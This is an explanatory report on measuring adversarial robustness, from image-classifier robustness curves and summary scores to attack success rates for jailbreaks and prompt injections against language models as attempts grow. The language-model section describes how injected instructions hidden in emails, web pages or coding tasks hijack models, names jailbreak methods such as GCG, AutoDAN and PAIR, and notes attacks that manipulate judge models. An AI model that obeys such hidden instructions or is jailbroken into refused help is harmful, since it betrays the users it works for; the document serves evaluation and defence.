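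The correction can be misleading when choosing between models on the same task. It doesn't change the order of A and B, because both have 90% clean accuracy. But suppose a model C has distances of 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7. It matches A on the five most robust inputs and gets the other five wrong before any attack. Over budgets up to 4/255, C's corrected score is 1.00 and A's is 0.94, even though A is more accurate than C at every budget below 4/255 and equally accurate from there on. C scores higher only because it already misclassifies, without an attack, the inputs that an attack could otherwise have made it get wrong.

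### Expected viable performance

A model that is right 20% of the time may be no more useful than one that is right 10% of the time, if nobody would use either. Expected viable performance (EVP) therefore counts area only while accuracy stays at or above a threshold τ:

$$\mathrm{EVP}(\tau)=\int_0^{D_\tau}\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

$D_\tau$ is the budget at which accuracy first falls below τ. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* gives the example of a machine that sorts post by reading handwriting. If an error rate above 5% would cost more than the machine saves, the threshold τ is 95%.

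| Threshold | EVP, model A | EVP, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 70% | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 3.9 | 5.1 |

EVP requires choosing a lowest acceptable accuracy instead of a largest budget, which a user may find easier to justify. But the score can change sharply when a model's accuracy is close to the threshold. B's accuracy is exactly 50% from 2/255 to just below 9/255, so raising the threshold from 50% to 51% cuts its EVP from 5.1 to 1.6 and puts A ahead. The paper leaves softer thresholds to future work.

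The ranking of real models also changes with the threshold. Among four ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, the one with ordinary training had the highest EVP at thresholds above about 95%. A network trained against ℓ2 perturbations of size 0.25 had the highest EVP between 85% and 95%, and networks trained against larger perturbations did best at lower thresholds.

For users without a threshold in mind, the paper suggests defaults based on how far accuracy exceeds guessing. The defaults are 25% accuracy for ten classes and 1.7% for 1,000. It's hard to think of a use for a classifier that is wrong 98% of the time, so the default for 1,000 classes removes most of the reason for having a threshold.

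### The Defense Optimality Index

An area of 4.3 means little without something to compare it with. Scionis and colleagues compare each model with an imaginary one that is as robust on every picture as the best real model in a pool is on that picture:

$$d^*(x)=\max_{f}\,d(x;f),\qquad \mathrm{DOI}(f)=\frac{\text{area under the curve of } f}{\text{area under the curve of } d^*}$$

The maximum runs over all models in the pool, and d(x; f) is the smallest perturbation that the attacks found for picture x on model f. Scionis and colleagues call the imaginary model's curve the defense frontier. It can be higher than every real model's curve, because different models may be robust on different pictures.

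Suppose the pool contains only A and B. If the same inputs are fragile for both, so that their distances pair up in the order listed, the larger distances in each pair are 0, 3, 3, 4, 4, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13. The area under the frontier is then 6.9, and the index is 62% for A and 88% for B. If the order is reversed for one of them, so that A's most fragile inputs are B's most robust ones, the area rises to 8.4 and the index falls to 51% for A and 73% for B, although neither curve has changed.

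On CIFAR-10, the best ℓ∞ score was 87.7%, for C6, and the best ℓ0 score was 72.2%, for C16. So even the leading models fall well short of the best the pool achieves on each picture, especially under ℓ0. A raw area couldn't show this gap or allow comparison between norms. But a score depends on which other models are in the pool, and adding a model that is unusually robust on some pictures lowers the other models' scores. Scionis and colleagues have published a fixed pool to keep scores comparable.

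Within one pool and norm, every model's area is divided by the same number, so the index ranks models exactly as the mean distance does. As Scionis and colleagues point out, this ranking doesn't require a reference budget, but it gives equal weight to every budget up to the end of the frontier, including any large enough to change the true class. They acknowledge that you can't tell from the area whether a model is stronger against small perturbations or large ones, and advise users to consider which part of the curve matters to them.

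### When a single number is enough

If one model's curve is above another's at every budget, the median, the mean, the area over any range from zero, EVP and the Defense Optimality Index will all rank the higher curve first or give a tie. Only the area divided by clean accuracy can rank the lower curve first, as it does with C and A. Under ℓ∞, C6's curve is above C9's throughout, and their index scores of 87.7% and 45.6% fairly summarise the gap between them.

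When the curves cross, a single number needs weights that say how much each budget matters for a particular use:

$$\text{expected accuracy}=\int \mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)\,p(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

EVP comes from a formula of this kind, with equal weights when nothing is known about how the system will be used. Suppose 70% of a system's inputs are clean, 20% come from attackers limited to 2/255, and 10% come from attackers limited to 6/255. Model A would then be right on 82% of inputs and model B on 78%. If the two groups of attackers swapped shares, A would fall to 74% and B would stay at 78%.

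The weights have to reflect the limits attackers face, because attackers don't pick budgets at random. Someone who can use 6/255 without being caught has no reason to stop at 2/255. If all attackers face the same limit, all the weight belongs on that budget, and ordinary robust accuracy there is the right summary.

In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six US election-security experts looked at physical examples of each attack and decided by majority vote which noise levels were imperceptible. This set the limits at 16/255 under ℓ∞, 2 under ℓ2 and 20 under ℓ1. For a machine that reads ballots, robust accuracy at those three budgets is more useful than the area under any of the curves. But *Busting the Paper Ballot* found perturbations noticeable at 16/255, so the ℓ∞ limit is uncertain, and a buyer would also want to know the robust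 accuracy at 8/255.

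## Language models: attack success against number of attempts

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and tokens have no natural ε. Deleting "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence, while a complete rewrite may preserve it. So researchers usually measure the attacker's effort in attempts, optimisation steps, queries or compute. They plot the attack success rate, which is the share of prompts on which the attack has worked so far, against this effort. If they count only prompts that the model handled correctly before the attack, the rate is 100% minus retention.

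Most of this work concerns two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model helps with something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in an email, web page or other material that the model reads while working for someone else.

### What takes the place of clean accuracy

Clean accuracy applies directly to a model that classifies text. For a chatbot, or an agent that uses tools such as a browser, the nearest equivalents are benchmark scores and behaviour on plain requests. Like clean accuracy, these are averages over ordinary inputs, so they can stay the same while a model becomes much easier or harder to attack.

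In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained text classifiers adversarially. After five rounds, attack success on several tasks had dropped from above 90% to below 20%, while accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved.

Two of Anthropic's models show a similar pattern, in that they responded almost identically to plain requests but differed more under attack. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's safety tests, in July 2026. Given plain requests in a coding tool, Opus 5 refused 89.00% of the malicious ones and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, refused 89.42%. Both helped with 99.82% of the legitimate ones. When an automated attacker hid instructions in coding tasks, 0.56% of its attempts succeeded against Opus 5 and 7.03% against Opus 4.8. The comparison is imperfect because refusing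 a malicious user is a different skill from ignoring a hidden instruction. A closer counterpart to clean accuracy would be the share of the same coding tasks that each model completes without hidden instructions.

A model can also do worse on one measure and better on the other. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, that model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared but did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test reported.

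### Two models that fail on 1% of attempts

Suppose two models each fail on 1% of single attempts. The first has a 1% chance of failing on each independent attempt, whatever the prompt. The second always fails on 1% of prompts and never fails on the rest. A test with one attempt per prompt can't distinguish them.

If a prompt fails with probability p on each attempt, it survives k attempts with probability (1−p)^k, so the chance of at least one failure is

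$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With p = 0.01 and k = 100, this gives an attack success rate of 63.4%. The second model's rate is still 1% after 100 attempts, because each prompt either always succeeds or always fails, so repeating it doesn't change the result.

Real models probably fall somewhere in between, with a different p for each prompt. The success rate is then the average of the formula over all prompts. For a given average p, the curve is lower when p varies between prompts than when every prompt has the same p, because more of the successes fall on prompts that the attacker has already broken.

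*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes the variation with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The share of prompts still unbroken after k attempts is then

$$1-\mathrm{ASR}(k)=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,\frac{\Gamma(\beta+k)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+k)}\approx\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,k^{-\alpha}$$

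ASR is the attack success rate, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The approximation holds for large k. The last column below uses α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, which also gives an average p of 1%.

| Attempts | Every prompt at 1% | 1% of prompts always fail | Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 1.0% | 21.7% |
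| 1,000 | 100.0% | 1.0% | 37.3% |

In the first column, each additional 100 attempts cuts the unbroken share by almost two-thirds. In the last column, multiplying the number of attempts by ten cuts it by about a fifth. Half of the prompts in the Beta example break less than once in 15,000 attempts. These resistant prompts determine the curve at large numbers of attempts, and a test with few attempts reveals very little about them.

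The formula counts a prompt as broken if any attempt succeeds, which suits an attacker who needs only one success. *The Great Pretender* (2026) also considers a stricter rule that measures how reliably an attack works by requiring every attempt to succeed. Success under this rule falls as attempts increase. After two attempts, it is 0.01% for the model whose prompts are each broken 1% of the time and 1% for the other, so the rule separates the two models quickly.

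### Curves that start together and separate

*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports results close to the invented example, with success rates for one sampled answer and for 50. Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B are small models that anyone can download.

| Attack | Gemma 3 1B, 1 → 50 answers | Llama 3.1 8B, 1 → 50 answers |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE-GCG | 37% → 84% | 37% → 68% |
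| GCG | 25% → 73% | 32% → 65% |
| AutoDAN | 61% → 96% | 71% → 96% |
| PAIR | 18% → 44% | 12% → 36% |
| BEAST | 9% → 27% | 21% → 52% |

Under REINFORCE-GCG, the models have the same attack success rate with one answer but differ by 16 percentage points with 50. Under GCG, Gemma looks safer with one answer but less safe with 50. Attack success against a version of Llama 3 trained with the circuit breakers defence stayed at or below 13% under all five attacks, even with 50 answers.

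Larger models also have flatter curves than equal rates would produce. The security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 with strong prompt injections, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. A Beta distribution fitted to the first two measurements is closer but still predicts about 85% at 100 attempts, 22 percentage points too high. Either the rates didn't follow a Beta distribution or the attempts weren't independent, and in both cases extrapolating from ten attempts would have been misleading.

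### Attacker compute and model size

Howe and colleagues measured attack effort in compute. They fine-tuned two families of models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion), on classification tasks such as recognising spam. Each attack searched for a short string of tokens that changed the model's answer when added to the input. Attack success rose smoothly with compute across the models and attacks they tested.

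To compare models of different sizes, they divided the compute used for the attack by the compute used to pretrain the model. Before adversarial training, attacks on Pythia spam classifiers that used 0.0001% of the pretraining compute succeeded about half the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of the pretraining compute, attacks with the same compute as before succeeded less than 10% of the time.

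Increasing model size alone did not reliably improve robustness. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model, which had 86.1% clean accuracy, and less than 20% of the time against the largest, which had 95.5%. On spam, clean accuracy was 98% for the smallest model and 99% for the largest, yet the attack succeeded more often against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against the one with 124 million.

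Howe and colleagues also found that, for a model of fixed size, when the defender doubled the compute for adversarial training, the attacker could keep a 2% success rate by less than doubling the compute for the attack. Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender. Howe and colleagues suggest that sufficiently large models might eventually take more compute to attack than to defend, but they are extrapolating from models that are small by current standards, on tasks much simpler than an agent's work.

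The amount of compute an attack uses also doesn't describe it completely. Training against strings at the end of a prompt didn't reliably protect models of any size when the attacker moved the string to the beginning.

### Prompt injection in system cards

Some developers now publish prompt-injection results at several attempt counts. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on a Gray Swan benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, selected because they worked on several models. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%, so one attempt against Sol was more likely to succeed than 15 against Opus 5. The size of Opus 5's advantage depends on the attempt count, since Sol's rate was about 15 times as high at one attempt and ten times as high at 15. The test conditions differed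 slightly because Gray Swan tested Claude models without additional safeguards and the others through public services that may have had some.

The same card contains a real example of two settings with nearly equal single-attempt success rates but very different numbers of broken scenarios. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, made 200 attempts at each scenario. Against Opus 5 with extended reasoning, it succeeded on 0.56% of attempts in coding tasks and 0.54% in tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen. But it broke 13 of 40 coding scenarios and only one of 14 computer-use scenarios. If every scenario had the same rate, Shade would have broken about 27 of the 40 and nine of the 14. With only 14 computer-use scenarios, part of the difference between the two settings may be chance, but chance doesn't plausibly explain why all of the roughly 15 computer-use successes came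 from one scenario.

In other cases the setting matters far more. VentureBeat compared results from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. In computer use, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on a single attempt, and 78.6% had succeeded by the 200th. If every attack had the same 17.8% chance of success on each independent attempt, the total would have reached that level after eight attempts.

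Attempt counts also leave out the attacker's skill. In September 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Fable 5.1 under the existing Shade attacker and under a stronger version, which Gray Swan had trained for longer on more varied attacks. Both made 200 attempts at each of the same 40 coding scenarios. These are the results with extended reasoning and without the filters that look for injected instructions:

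| Model | Existing attacker: attempts | Scenarios | Stronger attacker: attempts | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31/40 | 56.87% | 38/40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27/40 | 90.93% | 40/40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7/40 | 19.47% | 36/40 |

The stronger attacker reversed the ranking of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. It also broke nearly every scenario, so the number of broken scenarios now barely distinguishes the models, but the per-attempt rates still do.

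These figures describe whole products more than individual models, because a safety classifier passed suspected cyberattacks to the older Opus 4.8. Under the existing attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 and 57% of those sent to Opus 5. Under the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and every successful attack came from those answers, with none from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The reversal holds for users of the two products, but it doesn't show which underlying model is more robust on the same requests.

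Results from successive cards aren't directly comparable either. Opus 5's success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% in July and 4.8% in September. In between, Gray Swan's benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and testing had begun to include the switch to Opus 4.8. Gray Swan had also found that some earlier runs labelled as not using extended reasoning had used it.

Publishing results at several attempt counts was still unusual in mid-2026. According to a VentureBeat comparison, Anthropic gave results at 1, 10, 100 and 200 attempts, depending on the test. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no prompt-injection benchmark for Gemini 3.

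A low attack success rate may also mean that the test has become too easy. Anthropic retired an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes an automated attacker for testing and training models, reports that OpenAI's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests. When every model's attack success rate is near zero, only more attempts or a stronger attacker can tell them apart.

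### When the judge is wrong

An image attack succeeds if the model returns the wrong label, but deciding whether a jailbreak succeeded requires judging whether the model's answer is harmful. Researchers usually leave this to another language model, called the judge, which makes mistakes.

The judge's false alarms accumulate over repeated attempts, just as real failures do. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of its answers, independently each time. After 100 attempts per prompt, the measured success rate would be 39%. Harmful answers that the judge misses make the curve too low.

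*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrects success rates for the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful. Several attacks then look much weaker. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which samples many attempts and needs only one success, had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. If half of flagged answers are false alarms and the errors are independent, five flagged answers include at least one harmful one 97% of the time. But the errors may not be independent, since a judge that flags a harmless answer because of its topic may flag the next four for the same reason. People therefore still need to check a sample.

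An attacker can also target the judge. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) finds that attacks can manipulate judges' scores and that a judge's resistance depends heavily on its model and instructions. An attack that uses the judge's score to choose its next attempt may therefore score higher by manipulating the judge, without making the answers more harmful.

Some tests avoid this problem. Howe and colleagues focused on classification because the correct labels were known, and used a judge only for their one task with free-form answers. In Anthropic's browser tests, a program inside the simulated environment checks whether the injection succeeded.

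### Attempts are not a distance

An image's minimum adversarial distance is fixed for a given model and norm, but the number of attempts needed to make a language model fail on a prompt can change from run to run because each attempt succeeds with some probability. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 also permits the same perturbations for every attacker, whereas 100 attempts could be 100 samples from one prompt, 100 near-copies of it, or a search that uses each failure to choose the next attempt. As *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, these produce different curves, and each curve depends on the attack generator and the judge as well as the model.

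An attempt curve is therefore closer to the effort curve of an image attack than to a robustness curve. But an attacker who may write any text has no equivalent of the image attacker's fixed perturbation budget, so a level stretch may only mean that further attempts with this kind of attack don't help, and a different kind might still succeed.

Human attackers can change methods and continue for as long as they like. Willison (2026) discussed 6,000 failed attempts at prompt injection and warned that they don't guarantee a more sophisticated attack would fail. If the attempts were independent and all of one kind, 6,000 failures would put the success rate of that kind below about 0.05% with 95% confidence, but would not limit the success rate of other kinds.

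Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests are harsher than real attacks for two reasons. The test attacker practises on the same scenarios it will face, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up. Real attackers also increase their risk of detection by making repeated attempts. The detection argument is weaker when the attempts reach different people. An attacker can send one email with a hidden instruction to a thousand inboxes, making a thousand attempts even though each user receives only one.

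## What a robustness report should contain

A robust accuracy figure is hard to interpret unless readers know the perturbation norm and budget, how thorough the attack's search was, and which inputs the figure includes. Carlini and colleagues' checklist covers much of this, and later work supports a few additions. A report on a classifier should contain seven things.

1. The threat model, including the units of the budget. Readers need it to know which attacks would refute the claim. The units matter because a budget of 0.03 on rescaled pictures, like Galloway and colleagues', may be much smaller on the usual scale.
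2. Clean accuracy, along with that of a comparable model without the defence. The difference is what the defence costs when nobody is attacking.
3. The robustness curve, starting at zero, in every norm that matters for the intended use. Curves can cross, and a model that ranks first under one norm can rank near the bottom under another.
4. A table of exact values at a few fixed budgets, including the customary one (8/255 for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞). Nobody can read a one-point difference off a plot, and many older papers tested only at the customary budget.
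5. The name of each attack and the software used, with the number of steps, restarts and queries per input. The same attack can be strong in one library and very poor in another.
6. Results at two or more levels of effort, to show that searching harder no longer lowers the curve. Without them, a high curve may only mean that the attack was weak.
7. The smallest successful perturbation found for each input, together with the model and the code.

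The seventh item requires little data, only 1,000 numbers per norm for 1,000 test inputs. With these numbers, anyone can redraw the curve, calculate a different summary, or combine them with the results of a new attack. Releasing the model also saves other people a lot of work. Carlini and colleagues mention a 2018 review of defences in which the researchers spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them.

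A language-model report needs the same items with attempts in place of the budget, plus the judge and its error rate.

Carlini and colleagues warn against trusting any such list too much. They expect that completely ineffective defences could pass every item on theirs, and they note that some of the strongest defences, including Mądry and colleagues' networks, fail at least one. They consider an attack designed for the particular defence the most important part of an evaluation, because existing attacks with default settings may fail against a new defence.

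### The clean accuracy of a comparable model

Suppose a paper reports a robust model with 84% clean accuracy. The same network with ordinary training might score 86% or 94%, and a company might accept a loss of two points but not ten. Bunzel argues that robustness papers almost never give readers the second figure, and wants it to become a standard part of every evaluation. *VanillaBench* supplies it for the models on RobustBench. These are the average losses in clean accuracy, in percentage points:

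| Ranking | Robust models | Loss against the best standard model | Loss against the same or a similar design | Loss against exactly the same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

On ImageNet, the loss in clean accuracy looks about twice as large when a robust model is compared with the best standard model as when it is compared with a standard model of the same design. A researcher who wants to know how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy needs a comparison between models with the same design and training data, while a buyer who could deploy any model needs a comparison with the best one available.

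Comparing a robust model with a standard model of similar, but not identical, design can be misleading. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under ℓ2 has 95.51% clean accuracy, 0.17 points above the standard model that Bunzel matched it with, but the standard model is a much smaller network. The defence probably reduced clean accuracy, and the difference in network size hid the loss. Researchers can avoid this problem by training the same network without the defence themselves.

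### Robust accuracy and retention

Retention, unlike robust accuracy, leaves out the inputs that a model gets wrong when clean. For an ordinary classifier,

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\text{clean accuracy}\times\text{retention}$$

The two measures can rank models differently. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, adversarially trained several copies of WideResNet-28-10, a common network design, each at a different ℓ∞ budget. Two of them gave these results on CIFAR-10 under a PGD attack at 2/255:

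| Budget used in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | Retention at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 93.22% | 81.91% | 87.9% |
| 8/255 | 86.40% | 78.13% | 90.4% |

The network trained at 2/255 is more accurate both with and without the attack but has lower retention. The other network has higher retention only because it gets more pictures wrong without the attack, so robust accuracy is the better measure for choosing between them. Retention is useful for the narrower purpose of measuring how often an attack overturns a correct answer.

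Confusing retention with robust accuracy can create a large apparent difference where none exists. If one paper reported the second network's retention and another reported the first network's robust accuracy, the second network would seem to be ahead by more than eight points.

Retention also covers a different set of pictures for each model, even when all the models face the same test set, as in Huang and colleagues' comparison of encoders. Carlini and colleagues point out that some papers count an attack as successful whenever the model's answer changes, even if the original answer was wrong. If a model calls a cat a dog and the perturbation makes it answer "cat", those papers would count the attack as a success. A report should therefore state which inputs it includes and what it counts as a failure.

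### Uncertainty from the choice of test inputs

Test inputs are a sample, and a different sample would give a slightly different curve. At a single budget chosen in advance, the usual 95% interval for a measured accuracy p on N inputs is

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

The 95% confidence interval for robust accuracy measured on 1,000 test inputs is about ±3.1 percentage points at 50% accuracy and ±1.9 at 90%. With 10,000 inputs, it is about ±1.0 at 50%.

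A curve needs a wider margin, because a reader may look at any budget on it, and the chance that at least one of many intervals misses is greater than 5%. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a band for the whole curve. It applies because the curve is simply the share of inputs whose distance exceeds ε. If $\widehat{\mathrm{RA}}$ is the curve measured on N inputs and $\mathrm{RA}_a$ is the curve that the same attack would give on an unlimited supply of inputs, then

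$$\Pr\Big[\max_{\varepsilon}\big|\widehat{\mathrm{RA}}(\varepsilon)-\mathrm{RA}_a(\varepsilon)\big|>t\Big]\le 2e^{-2Nt^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives $t=\sqrt{\ln(40)/(2N)}$, which is ±4.3 points for 1,000 inputs and ±1.4 points for 10,000. This band applies to all budgets simultaneously, whatever the curve's shape. It is wider than necessary near 0% and 100%, where accuracy varies less from sample to sample.

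In *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) apply the same inequality to text classifiers. They estimate the share of texts whose label a paraphrase could change, and plot it against how far the paraphrase may move from the original, as measured by a second language model. They use the simple bound only for a classifier fixed in advance, and derive separate bounds for classifiers chosen using the data. The same problem arises in image evaluations if someone tests 50 models on the same 1,000 pictures and reports the best one, because the ordinary band is too narrow for that model.

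The band also doesn't account for the possibility that the attack was too weak. Its upper end is still a valid upper limit on robust accuracy, but a stronger attack could reduce accuracy below its lower end. Only certified accuracy, with its own band, can provide a lower limit.

### Comparing two models on the same inputs

Suppose two models have 52% and 50% robust accuracy at the same attack budget. If the evaluator tested them on separate sets of 1,000 images, the difference would be 2.0 ± 4.4 points, which could easily be due to chance.

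Testing both on the same 1,000 pictures can give a much clearer answer. Pictures that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the difference. If b pictures defeat only the second model and c defeat only the first, the difference and its 95% interval are

$$\frac{b-c}{N}\ \pm\ \frac{1.96}{N}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}$$

The difference is 2.0 ± 1.5 points with b = 40 and c = 20, and 2.0 ± 3.4 points with b = 160 and c = 140. McNemar's test, which treats each disagreement as a coin toss, gives the same conclusions. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would occur a little over 1% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 160 to 140 about 27% of the time.

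Readers need the per-input distances to calculate whether a lead is significant, because the two overall accuracies don't show how many disagreements there were. They can dismiss a lead of one picture in 1,000 without the distances, because no number of disagreements could make it significant. I3's first place on ImageNet in Scionis and colleagues' comparison rests on a lead of this size.

The evaluator can also use the distances to compare whole curves with a paired bootstrap. This means drawing 1,000 inputs at random from the test set, allowing repeats and keeping each input's two distances together, then recalculating the difference between the curves. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the difference varies at each budget, or how much the difference in area under the curves varies.

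### Variation between training runs

A paired test compares two particular networks. It can't show that one training method is better than another, because the same method produces a different network with each random seed. The seed is a number that controls the initial weights and the order of the training images.

In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in the seed. They stopped training each network when it reached 99.4% clean accuracy, and the standard deviation of clean accuracy was 0.057 points. They tried to prove each network's robustness on the same 100 digits at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.007. Certified accuracy averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. They also surveyed 11 papers that reported improvements of 2 to 10 points in certified robustness, and none gave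 confidence intervals.

This variation looks especially large when measured at a single budget. Average certified accuracy fell from 81.6% at a budget of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 percentage points per 0.001. If changing the seed shifted the budget at which a network's accuracy fell by only about 0.001, that could explain most of the spread. Some of the variation may also come from how easy each network was to analyse, because the networks were trained normally and Le and Cao gave their proof software five minutes per digit.

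Networks trained to resist attacks seem to vary much less. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports five runs on a version of CIFAR-100 with very unequal class sizes, with standard deviations of 0.27 points for clean accuracy and 0.15 points for accuracy under PGD. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), robust accuracy varied by 0.2 to 0.7 points across three seeds, depending on the method. These figures suggest that a five-point gap between two adversarial training methods is unlikely to be luck, but a half-point gap may be.

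Three seeds are common but give little precision. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compares the ordinary accuracy of two versions of a system over three seeds. The average difference was 0.10 points, with a 95% interval from −0.62 to 0.82. With so few runs, the interval extends 4.3 standard errors each way instead of the usual two.

A user deploys only one network, so picking the best seed seems reasonable if the evaluator chooses it on one set of inputs and reports its robustness on another. Le and Cao argue that choosing a seed by its test result is a form of tuning on the test data. They split their 100 inputs in half and found that, on MNIST, the seeds that did well on one half mostly did well on the other. On photographs of frost on Mars, the link was weak.

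### A table of five budgets, checked

Hou and Liu mainly study a network that takes the attack budget as an extra input and adjusts its internal values accordingly. They train it at ℓ∞ budgets of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels, and a setting called M controls how often the budget is zero. Raising M from 1 to 2 increases the share of clean training pictures from 20% to 33%. The table shows the results for WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10. Its last column gives a 95% margin for the difference, calculated as if each figure came from a separate set of 10,000 pictures.

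| Budget | M = 1 | M = 2 | Difference | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.19% | 94.56% | +0.37 | ±0.64 |
| 1/255 | 88.98% | 88.49% | −0.49 | ±0.88 |
| 2/255 | 82.62% | 82.32% | −0.30 | ±1.05 |
| 4/255 | 69.40% | 68.87% | −0.53 | ±1.28 |
| 8/255 | 48.27% | 46.63% | −1.64 | ±1.38 |

Hou and Liu don't state how many test pictures they used. They almost certainly used the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000, since 94.19% of 1,000 isn't a whole number.

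The loss of 1.64 points at 8/255 is larger than its margin, but the gain of 0.37 points on clean pictures is within its margin. A paired comparison would probably have narrower margins, because networks tend to misclassify the same pictures. The clean gain would be significant if the two networks disagreed on fewer than about 356 pictures. But if someone picks out 8/255 because it has the largest of five differences, the margin should be about ±1.8, and the loss is not significant either.

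The training runs were not repeated, so the drop in accuracy may also depend on the seed. Accuracy at 8/255 keeps falling, to 45.36% and then 43.71%, as M rises further, which suggests a real effect in this network. But in the smaller ResNet-18, the same change from M = 1 to M = 2 raised accuracy at 8/255 by 1.40 points.

The choice of attack matters far more than any of this. The table uses PGD with 20 steps. For M = 2, Hou and Liu also ran AutoAttack, which lowered accuracy at 8/255 from 46.63% to 24.47%. A network with ordinary adversarial training at 8/255 dropped only from 45.09% to 37.51%. The new network is 1.5 points ahead under PGD but 13 points behind under AutoAttack. Under AutoAttack, it does worse than the best adversarially trained network at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, although Hou and Liu write that it matches or beats the best one at every budget under all their attacks. They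 give no AutoAttack result for M = 1, so readers can't tell whether the loss of 1.64 points would remain under a stronger attack.

The threat model is also unusual, because the evaluator adjusts the network to the attacker's budget, which must be known. The figures in each column above therefore come from five differently adjusted networks and don't form one classifier's robustness curve. With ResNet-18, the network scores 93.85% on clean images when set for no attack, and 45.16% at 8/255 when set for that budget. Its clean accuracy falls to 87.44% if it is always set for 8/255, and its accuracy at 8/255 falls to 11.68% if it is always set for no attack. Hou and Liu acknowledge that the budget must be known, and leave unknown budgets to future work.

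### A short model report

A report on one classifier can fit on a page. The model and all the figures in this example are invented.

> The model is a WideResNet-28-10 that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes. The attacker knows the model's weights, tries to cause any wrong label, and may change pixel values, which range from 0 to 1, within the budgets below. The model isn't given the budget. Its clean accuracy is 91.2%, compared with 95.8% for the same network with ordinary training on the same data.

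| ℓ∞ budget | Robust accuracy | ℓ2 budget | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.2% | 0 | 91.2% |
| 2/255 | 83.9% | 0.25 | 79.0% |
| 4/255 | 73.6% | 0.5 | 62.3% |
| 8/255 | 51.4% | 1.0 | 27.5% |
| 16/255 | 15.2% | 2.0 | 2.1% |

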